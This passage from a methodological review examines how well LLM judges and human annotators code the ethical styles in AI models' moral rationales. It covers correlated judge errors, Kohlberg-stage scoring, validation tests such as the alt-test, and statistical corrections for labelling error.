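The overlaps are also not corrected for chance. Two participants who each tick two of the ten principles at random have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.14, which rises to 0.27 if they each tick four. Part of the frontier models' lead could therefore come from ticking more principles per item. A fair comparison would estimate chance overlap separately for people and models, using how many principles each group ticked and how often it used each one.

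### What a unanimous panel is worth

Researchers often use several judge models and treat agreement between them as confirmation. This works if the judges make different mistakes. If they share mistakes, the panel contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. A standard formula estimates how many:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as k votes when r is 0 and as one vote when r is 1.

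In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs each labelled by 100 people. A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

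The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using models from different companies did not eliminate the correlation, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

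Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three tasks of this kind, about twice the figure for the models. The estimate assumes that people's labels are interchangeable. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also be defensible minority readings.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models to form a mixed panel of 11 raised this to 3.8 votes, but the panel's majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

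Neither study used codes for ethical style. The correlation could be lower with such codes, or higher if the models have all learned the same textbook account of deontology. Measuring it would require a sample of rationales with trusted codes.

### Thirteen models at the top of Kohlberg's scale

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, March 2026) depends heavily on agreement between judge models. The researchers gave six dilemmas, including Heinz's, to 13 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 8B and four Qwen3 models. Each model answered under three kinds of prompt, which produced more than 600 responses. A judge model then assigned each response a primary Kohlberg stage, with a confidence score and an explanation, and added a secondary stage in borderline cases.

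Of the responses, 55% were rated at stage 5 and 31% at stage 6, for a total of 86%. According to the paper, about half of human reasoning is typically at stage 4 and only a fifth at the top two stages. Kasat and colleagues argue that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

They checked the scoring with three judges: GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama-3. The appendix reports these results as inter-judge reliability:

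| Judge model | Mean stage | Standard deviation | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.42 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.47 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3 | 5.35 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

Two judges can have similar averages without agreeing on individual responses. If each puts half the responses at stage 5 and half at stage 6, both have a mean of 5.5, whether they match on every response or on none. The standard deviations can't measure the spread of individual scores. Whole-number stages with a mean of 5.42 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49, so the reported 0.31 probably describes averages, perhaps one for each model. The appendix gives no coefficient for how often the judges chose the same stage for the same response.

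The stage distribution is also uncertain. In the overall figures, 10% of responses are at stage 4 and 4% are below it. But the breakdown by model shows stage 4 only for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of all responses. In both versions, most responses are at the highest stages.

No person checked the stages the judge assigned, and Kasat and colleagues leave that to future work. They infer that the scoring is most reliable where they used it most, because the judge's confidence averaged 0.87 for stages 5 and 6 and 0.71 for stages 3 and 4. But a judge that mistook any mention of human dignity for stage 6 reasoning would also have high confidence scores.

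If judges treat moral vocabulary as evidence of moral reasoning, that mistake could produce both their similar averages and the high stages. Words such as "rights", "dignity" and "universal principle" are typical of Kohlberg's top stages, and training also encourages chatbots to use them. Judges with similar training may all make the same mistake. The teachers who scored Kohlberg's interviews poorly seem to have made a comparable one, because the content of the statements influenced their scores.

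Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that inflated scoring couldn't explain why each model reached nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. That is true if the judges added the same amount to every score, but not if they responded to vocabulary, because a model may use the same elevated style in a dilemma about a stolen drug as in one about a runaway trolley.

Judging by the paper's other results, moral vocabulary may explain some of the scores, but probably not all of them. The two models with the richest moral vocabulary, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had high average stages of 6.00 and 5.56, while GPT-4o and the two Llama models had sparse vocabularies and averaged 5.22. But Qwen3-30B Coder also used sparse moral language and averaged 5.33, above the 5.00 of the similarly sized Qwen3-32B.

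Rewriting the responses would directly test whether judge models are scoring style instead of moral reasoning. "Heinz's dignity and autonomy require that he stay out of prison" expresses a worry about punishment in lofty words, while "Nobody would agree to rules that let a sick person die for someone else's profit" makes a more principled argument in plain words. The judges would be scoring style if they rated the first higher and trained annotators rated the second higher.

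### Comparing a judge model with each annotator

Researchers usually validate a judge model by measuring how often it matches the annotators' majority code. A match rate of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because individual annotators also depart from the majority. It would be impressive if a typical annotator matched the others' majority 75% of the time, but poor if that figure were 95%.

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test, or alt-test, uses the annotators themselves as the standard. It needs at least three of them, and usually 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

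1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each rationale, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the judge model's code, and the share who chose the held-out annotator's code.
3. Count how often the judge model does at least as well as the held-out annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge model.
4. Test whether the judge model's rate is significantly above the annotator's rate minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
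5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and accept the judge model if it passes against at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a judge model does better than a trained annotator on 12 of 100 rationales, worse on 16 and equally well on 72. With ties counted for both, the model's rate is 0.84 and the annotator's is 0.88. The difference of 0.04 is within the allowance of 0.15, and the p-value is about 0.02 before the correction.

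In January 2025, Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one prompting method. Results varied within datasets. When assessing emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities.

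The test has two weaknesses for ethical coding. When annotators are unreliable and there are many codes, often neither the model nor the held-out annotator matches any other annotator. These ties count in the model's favour, so the test could be too easy to pass for a seven-code scheme with poor human agreement. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with separate categories, the ideal judge under the test always gives the majority's code. Such a judge would erase the minority readings that perspectivists want to keep.

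### Replacing one person's code

The alt-test requires the same people to code every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement in November 2026. Their procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human codes for each one, and replaces one of the three with the judge model's code. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the two panels:

score = alpha with the model − alpha with people only + 0.1 × (1 − alpha with people only)

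The last term allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. A judge model passes if the score is above zero in at least 95% of the resamples.

One of the 20 datasets, Scruples, contains moral verdicts on real-life anecdotes. The human annotators had an alpha of 0.38, so the allowance is about 0.06. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.45, while using Qwen3-14B instead lowered it to 0.10. Scruples is closer to ethical coding than most validation data, but its annotators judged conduct rather than classifying reasons.

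Across all the datasets, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) when they reasoned step by step. The figure rises to 47% if only each model's best prompt is counted, but that gives each model several attempts at the same test. The result depended more on the dataset than on the model. All the models tested on restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on persuasion, so a model that has passed with one codebook needs to be tested again with another.

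The judge model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. Omar and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model may be better than another annotator. For mixed rationales, it could also mean that the model always picks the most common reading. For studies of disagreement, they offer a stricter version of the test, in which a judge fails if it raises agreement by more than the allowance.

Another version of the test compares the model with each group of annotators separately. On ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed when all annotators were pooled: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its smaller open model Gemma 3 12B. Gemma also passed in all 13 demographic groups, but the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A study of moral rationales could instead group annotators by ethical outlook and check whether the judge model codes like the utilitarians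 but not like the deontologists. Each group would need at least three annotators per rationale.

Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because even random codes can pass when alpha is below 0.1. The test also can't detect mistakes that people and models share, such as coding every mention of "duty" as deontology.

### Rare codes and mixed rationales

A judge model can do well overall by giving the most common answer. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave similarly lopsided scores and passed the test for consistency, although its scores for the summaries overall correlated at only 0.12 with people's. A judge that calls nearly everything deontological could pass in the same way on a dilemma that attracts mostly deontological reasons. Researchers should therefore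 report how many cases of each code the judge misses and how many it adds, alongside the same figures for each held-out annotator.

Mixed rationales need a separate test as well. Suppose 80 of 100 rationales are clear, and both the judge model and a typical annotator match the other annotators on 95% of them. On the 20 mixed ones, the annotator matches 60% of the time and the judge 45%. The judge's overall agreement is then 85% and the annotator's 88%, a gap of three points, but the gap is 15 points on the mixed rationales, which are the hardest to code. Twenty texts are too few to measure that gap, so the validation sample should contain about 100 mixed rationales, even if they are less common in the full data.

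The annotators should record response sets for these texts as well as a dominant style, so that high agreement doesn't merely reflect shared tie-breaks. The human checks in the MoralLens study and in Huang and colleagues' study could not establish whether models can replace annotators, because neither measured agreement among annotators on a large enough sample.

A judge model might code clear rationales well enough but fail on mixed ones. A team could then use it for the clear texts and send the rest to people, which would still avoid most of the human coding. The team would first have to test how well the model identifies mixed rationales, since any misclassified as clear would never reach an annotator.

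## How coding disagreement changes a model's moral profile

A judge model or human annotator can miscode one rationale in five and still produce an accurate moral profile. If as many deontological rationales are coded as utilitarian as the reverse, the errors cancel out in each style's share. If most of the errors add to one style's count, they can change which style appears most common. If errors are more frequent for one model's rationales than for another's, they can change how the models rank.

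### How wrong labels move the shares

Suppose annotators code 90% of deontological rationales as deontological, but also give that code to 30% of utilitarian ones. If a model's true deontology share is θ, the share they report will be

observed = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

A model with a true deontological share of 40% will appear to have a share of 54% (0.36 + 0.18), and one with a true share of 60% will appear to have 66% (0.54 + 0.12). The first model is mostly utilitarian but looks mostly deontological, and the gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points to 12.

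The order of the two models stays the same because the same error rates apply to both. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.60, the difference between the rates at which annotators apply the deontology code to deontological and to utilitarian rationales. The gap keeps its direction as long as the first rate is higher. Each model's observed share of deontological rationales is much less reliable. With these error rates, any model with a true share above one third will look mostly deontological.

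Anyone who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards:

true = (observed − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)

This correction turns 54% back into 40% and 66% back into 60%. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models.

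### Errors that differ between models

The correction above assumes that annotators make the same errors on every model's rationales, but a model's writing style can affect how easy its reasons are to recognise. For example, the first model might often write "we have a duty to save the most lives", leading annotators to code 50% of its utilitarian rationales as deontological. If the second model states its calculations plainly, annotators might miscode only 10% of its utilitarian rationales. The models would then appear to have deontology shares of 66% and 58%, reversing their ranking.

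| Deontology share | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 60% |
| Observed, same errors for both | 54% | 66% |
| Observed, different errors | 66% | 58% |
| Different errors, corrected with pooled rates | 57% | 43% |

In the last row, a researcher estimates the error rates by checking 100 rationales from each model and pooling them. Annotators miscoded 30 of the first model's 60 utilitarian rationales and 4 of the second model's 40, which gives a pooled rate of 34%. Correcting with that rate widens the false gap from 8 points to 14.

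An overall kappa would not show whether coding errors had reversed the models' ranking. If two annotators make these errors independently, their kappa on the 200 rationales is about 0.38 when the errors are the same for both models and 0.41 when the errors reverse the ranking. Kappa is based on matches across the whole set, regardless of which model wrote the mismatched rationales or which style gained from the mistakes. Two annotators who applied the same wrong coding rule could even reach a kappa of 1 with the ranking still reversed.

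*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal of this kind on biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did noticeably better on Qwen's.

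### Claims about a dominant style

Coding errors are most likely to undermine the claim that a model is mainly deontological when they run in one direction. The number of errors needed to change the result depends on the leading style's margin. Suppose 21 of a model's 60 rationales are coded as deontology and 15 as justice. If a second annotator moved four of them from deontology to justice, justice would lead by 19 to 17. The two annotators would agree on 93% of the rationales but name different dominant styles.

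Coding disagreement is somewhat less likely to change which principle ranks first when the margin is wide. In their August 2026 comparison, Machidon and colleagues found that avoiding harm was the most common principle in the commonsense cases for every group. It made up 41.3% of people's selections, 34.7% of those from three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and 37.7% of those from the open models. In the justice cases, people chose "deserved" more often than "not deserved" (52.0% to 37.3%), while the frontier models chose "not deserved" slightly more often (46.0% to 44.0%). Labelling alone does not explain this difference, because the participants were explaining their own verdicts.

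Confusing two neighbouring codes matters less when a claim is about a broader group that includes both, much as weighted kappa penalises such confusions less. If annotators often confuse virtue with care but seldom confuse either with utilitarianism, the combined share of virtue and care is still reliable even though the separate shares are not.

### Claims about differences between models

Coding errors common to all the models shrink the measured differences between them, so they mostly hide real differences. A false or reversed difference can appear only if the errors vary by model, or by chance in a small sample.

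Judge models make errors that vary by model when they judge the quality of answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. A human user had already voted on each pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the systems differently from the human voters on only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 differed on 6, and GPT-6 Luna on 15. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than human voters did, and all five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than the voters did.

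A second judge was useful mainly when the first one was poor. Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the human winner for 22 of these and were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. Keeping only the conclusions it shared with Haiku left 8, of which 7 were right. A researcher without human votes would see two judges agreeing in both cases, and couldn't tell whether the second judge had removed errors or made no difference.

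Changing the judge usually affects the middle of a ranking more than the top and bottom. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that replacing a Gemini judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed the order of about 8 of 45 pairs of models on one benchmark, mostly in the middle of the ranking. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), only the weakest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, put a different model first on a mental-health benchmark, although the winner on a second benchmark was less stable. If these patterns carry over to ethical codes, a 40-point difference in deontology shares will probably persist when the judge changes, but a 5-point difference may well disappear or reverse.

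The closest evidence on how coding errors affect the share of each code comes from Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o models to redo 37 annotation tasks from the social sciences. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether one group of texts contained more of a category than another, which is also how researchers compare two models' moral profiles. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missed differences were more common than false ones, as one would expect if errors usually shrink the differences between groups.

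Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between human agreement on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions. They had removed ambiguous texts on which annotators disagreed, so the test provides little evidence about mixed rationales. For clear texts, though, high human agreement does not guarantee that comparisons based on a judge model's labels are sound.

### Claims about consistency across dilemmas

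Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's moral reasoning changes with the dilemma. In June 2025, Hota and Jokinen found sharp shifts. In March 2026, Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models and found "near-robotic" consistency, with average Kohlberg stages ranging from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

Both results could be right, because one comes from coding moral stage and the other from coding ethical style. A model can appeal to rights in one dilemma and to the greatest good in the next, and a judge may put both answers at stage 5. But coding errors could also produce either result. A model will look consistent if the judge gives almost every answer a high stage, and random mistakes in coding ethical style will make any model look changeable.

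Kasat and colleagues' main statistic, an intraclass correlation above 0.90, is weaker evidence for their claim than it seems. The version they describe is unaffected by differences between the dilemmas' averages, so it would have been the same if every model had scored a full stage lower on the stolen food dilemma. The narrow range of the averages supports the claim better, provided the judge can recognise lower stages.

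In Hota and Jokinen's study, each model wrote only ten rationales per dilemma, so recoding one shifts ten percentage points from one ethical style to another. Even with perfect coding, each style's share would vary a lot by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of giving a utilitarian reason in any rationale, whatever the dilemma, its highest and lowest utilitarian shares across six dilemmas would differ by about 40 points on average.

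The utilitarian pattern in the bridge dilemma is probably real despite coding disagreement. All five models showed it, and one published rationale names "the ethical principle of utility", so an annotator would have little reason to code it differently. Hota and Jokinen give the shares only as charts, but suppose a model had 8 utilitarian rationales out of 10 for the bridge and 1 out of 10 for the promotion. A second annotator would have to change seven codes to remove that gap, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. If the counts were 6 and 4, changing one code in each dilemma would remove the gap.

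The finding that Mistral used nearly every code is much weaker, because random coding errors also spread a model's rationales across codes. If a model's 60 rationales were all deontological, and an annotator coded 80% of them correctly and assigned the rest at random to the other six codes, about six of the seven codes would appear in the model's profile on average. Mistral may have reasoned more broadly than the other models, but one annotator's codes can't establish that.

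The wording of the dilemmas may also have affected the codes. Hota and Jokinen point out that one option in the promotion dilemma contains the words "fairness matters". A model that chose this option and repeated its wording could receive a justice code without leaning towards justice in particular. Rewriting the options in neutral language would help, but collecting more rationales for the same dilemma would not, because the error would recur with every run.

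The models' reasons probably did change between some dilemmas, but this doesn't show that they had "no consistent ethical orientation". Someone who always puts preventing deaths first and loyalty second would be consistent, yet would give utilitarian reasons in the bridge dilemma and care reasons in the wedding one. To test for consistency, researchers could vary one feature of a dilemma at a time, such as the number of people on the bridge, and see whether the reasons change predictably.

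### Claims about scale and training

Larger or differently trained models may write differently, which can change the coding errors and make it look as if their moral reasoning has changed. Kasat and colleagues report that larger models tended to reach higher stages, with a rank correlation of 0.52. But the judge also gave higher stages to denser and syntactically more complex text. Such surface features explained 68% of the variation in average stage, compared with 27% for model size alone. Models trained for reasoning averaged 387 words per answer and ordinary chat models 241, and longer answers give a judge more moral vocabulary to react to.

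The effects researchers look for can be small. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026) compared five frontier models with and without extended reasoning. The shares of ethical frameworks moved by 2 to 5 points per model, and every interval included zero. Extended reasoning changed the label on the rationale more often than it changed the verdict. If it also made rationales slightly harder to code, that could account for a shift of this size. In the opening example, raising the error rate from 30% to 35% would add 3 points to the first model's deontology share with no change in its reasoning.

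Claims about training therefore need error rates for each version of a model. It would also help to have annotators code rationales shortened to similar lengths with the reasons kept intact. If the shift then disappears, it probably came from the writing.

### Correcting the shares

With more than two codes, the correction uses a full confusion matrix. If m(k, v) is the probability that annotators enter code v when the true code is k, then

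observed share of v = Σ p(k) × m(k, v)

where p(k) is the true share of code k and the sum runs over all codes. Researchers estimate the matrix from a checked sample and solve the equations for p. Seven codes require 42 separate error rates, so the sample must contain plenty of rationales for every code, including rare ones.

These corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied one to a model's labels for 2,977 British police incident logs, and the estimated share of logs with signs of substance misuse fell from 12.8% to 5.0%.

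Uncertainty about the error rates also makes the result uncertain. If the 30% rate in the opening example came from only 50 utilitarian rationales, its 95% interval would run from about 19% to 44%, and the first model's true share could be from 22% to 49%. The model would still be mostly utilitarian, but we could conclude little else. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, accounts for this uncertainty by resampling both the models' answers and the annotated data used to estimate the judge's errors.

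The correction doesn't work when a judge never uses a code. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged no failures, so there was nothing to scale up. The same problem would arise if a judge never coded an explanation as care ethics. The formula can also return a negative share when the observed share is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero.

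That paper measured its judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI reviews and had to assume that they also held for pairs of human reviews, which it calls plausible but untested. Researchers must make a similar assumption when they measure coding errors on one set of dilemmas and use them to correct a moral profile from another. As *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains, a convenient validation set gives the wrong correction if some kinds of item are harder to label and also more common in the full data than in the validation set. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of rationales from the data they want to correct.

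*Prediction-powered inference* is a method that doesn't require stable error rates across models. It starts from the human codes and uses the judge only to adjust them:

share = human share in sample + λ × (judge share overall − judge share in sample)

For example, annotators might code 200 randomly chosen rationales from a model and find that 41% are deontological. The judge labels 56% of the same 200 as deontological, and 54% of several thousand others from that model. The sample therefore seems slightly more deontological than the model's rationales overall, so the estimate should be a little lower than 41%. The size of the correction depends on the weight λ, which reflects how well the judge's codes track the annotators'. For a judge with the error rates in the opening example, λ would be about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 39.8%. If the judge's codes were unrelated to the annotators',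 λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay at about 41%.

In Fiedler's biology case, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The method is also expensive because it needs a new human sample for every model. With the judge in the example, it makes 200 human codes only about as informative as 300, no matter how many rationales the judge labels.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, while mixing in uncorrected model labels gave 30% to 40%. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives, but they increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected result of "no significant difference between the models" may therefore only mean that the data are insufficient to detect one.

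### Uncertainty from annotators and rules

Most intervals for moral profiles show how the result might change with other rationales but not with other annotators, because they are calculated as if the annotators were fixed. Researchers can account for both kinds of variation by resampling annotators, each with all their codes, as well as rationales.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring annotators' habits. In one of their datasets, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested whether 5,000 ratings were enough to tell them apart. The p-value was 0.045 when they kept each sampled annotator's ratings together, but 0.019 when they drew ratings separately for each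 conversation, which ignored annotators' habits and made the evidence look stronger than it was.

Few studies of moral rationales have enough annotators for this. Suppose three annotators code thousands of rationales from two models and find these deontology shares:

| Annotator | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| 3 | 66% | 79% | 13 points |

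If the three annotators are treated as a sample of possible annotators, the 95% interval for Model A's share of deontological rationales runs from about 19% to 85%, and coding more rationales would hardly narrow it. But the annotators nearly agree on the difference between the models, which has an interval of 9.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The evidence is therefore too weak to call Model A mostly deontological, but quite strong that Model B is more deontological than Model A. This comparison is valid only if the same people code both models' rationales, and they should not know which model wrote each one.

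The aggregation rule is another source of uncertainty. As the bridge rationale showed, the same list of reasons can count as mostly deontological or entirely consequentialist, depending on the rule. Researchers can recalculate the profile under every rule they consider defensible and report which conclusions hold under all of them. The written criteria can also affect the results. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote philosophers' scoring criteria to meet a moral reasoning benchmark's own standard of generality, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points, which undercut the benchmark's pessimistic conclusion.

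Here too, researchers should fix the rules in advance and publish every outcome. Baumann and colleagues found that by choosing among the models and prompts they tested, someone could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. If a conclusion holds under four of five rules, that does not make it 80% likely to be true, since the rules may share a flaw and some suit the research question better than others.

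### Correction without a true label

All these corrections compare annotators' codes with a "true" code, but a mixed rationale may not have one. If a rationale appeals equally to duty and consequences, it seems odd to say that an annotator who chose deontology made an error.

The objection is sound if "true" means the one correct reading of the text, but the reference can instead be a specified procedure. For example, five trained annotators who don't know which model wrote the rationale could each code its deciding reason using a published codebook, with the majority code as the reference. The corrected share then estimates the share this procedure would give if applied to every rationale, and an "error" is a code that differs from the one the procedure would give. Another team could use a different procedure and get a different profile without either team having made a mistake.

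Instead of a single label, the procedure can also produce a soft label, such as 0.6 deontology and 0.4 utilitarianism, which preserves minority readings. Prediction-powered inference works equally well with these fractions because it requires only an average.

Correcting a model's codes against a human reference can't improve the reference itself. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, code teachers' messages to a chatbot. The people agreed with one another much more than with the models (a Jaccard overlap of 0.52 against 0.30). Yet an education expert who compared the codes without knowing their source showed no clear preference, choosing the human codes in 51.5% of cases and the models' in 48.5%. For several codes, the expert rejected readings that the people shared. One expert's preferences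 don't settle who was right, but correcting the models towards the human codes would have built those disputed readings into the results.

Researchers can report a range for rationales that remain ambiguous under any procedure. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, tended to disagree about the same political texts that divided human annotators. They propose using disagreement between models to mark ambiguous texts and calculate bounds on the final result.

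A simple way to set limits on a model's deontology share is to assign every disputed rationale first to one code and then to the other, as with the "mixed" code. A share between 40% and 65% is too uncertain to name a dominant style. But if the same method puts a second model between 68% and 80%, the second model is more deontological however the disputed rationales are settled.
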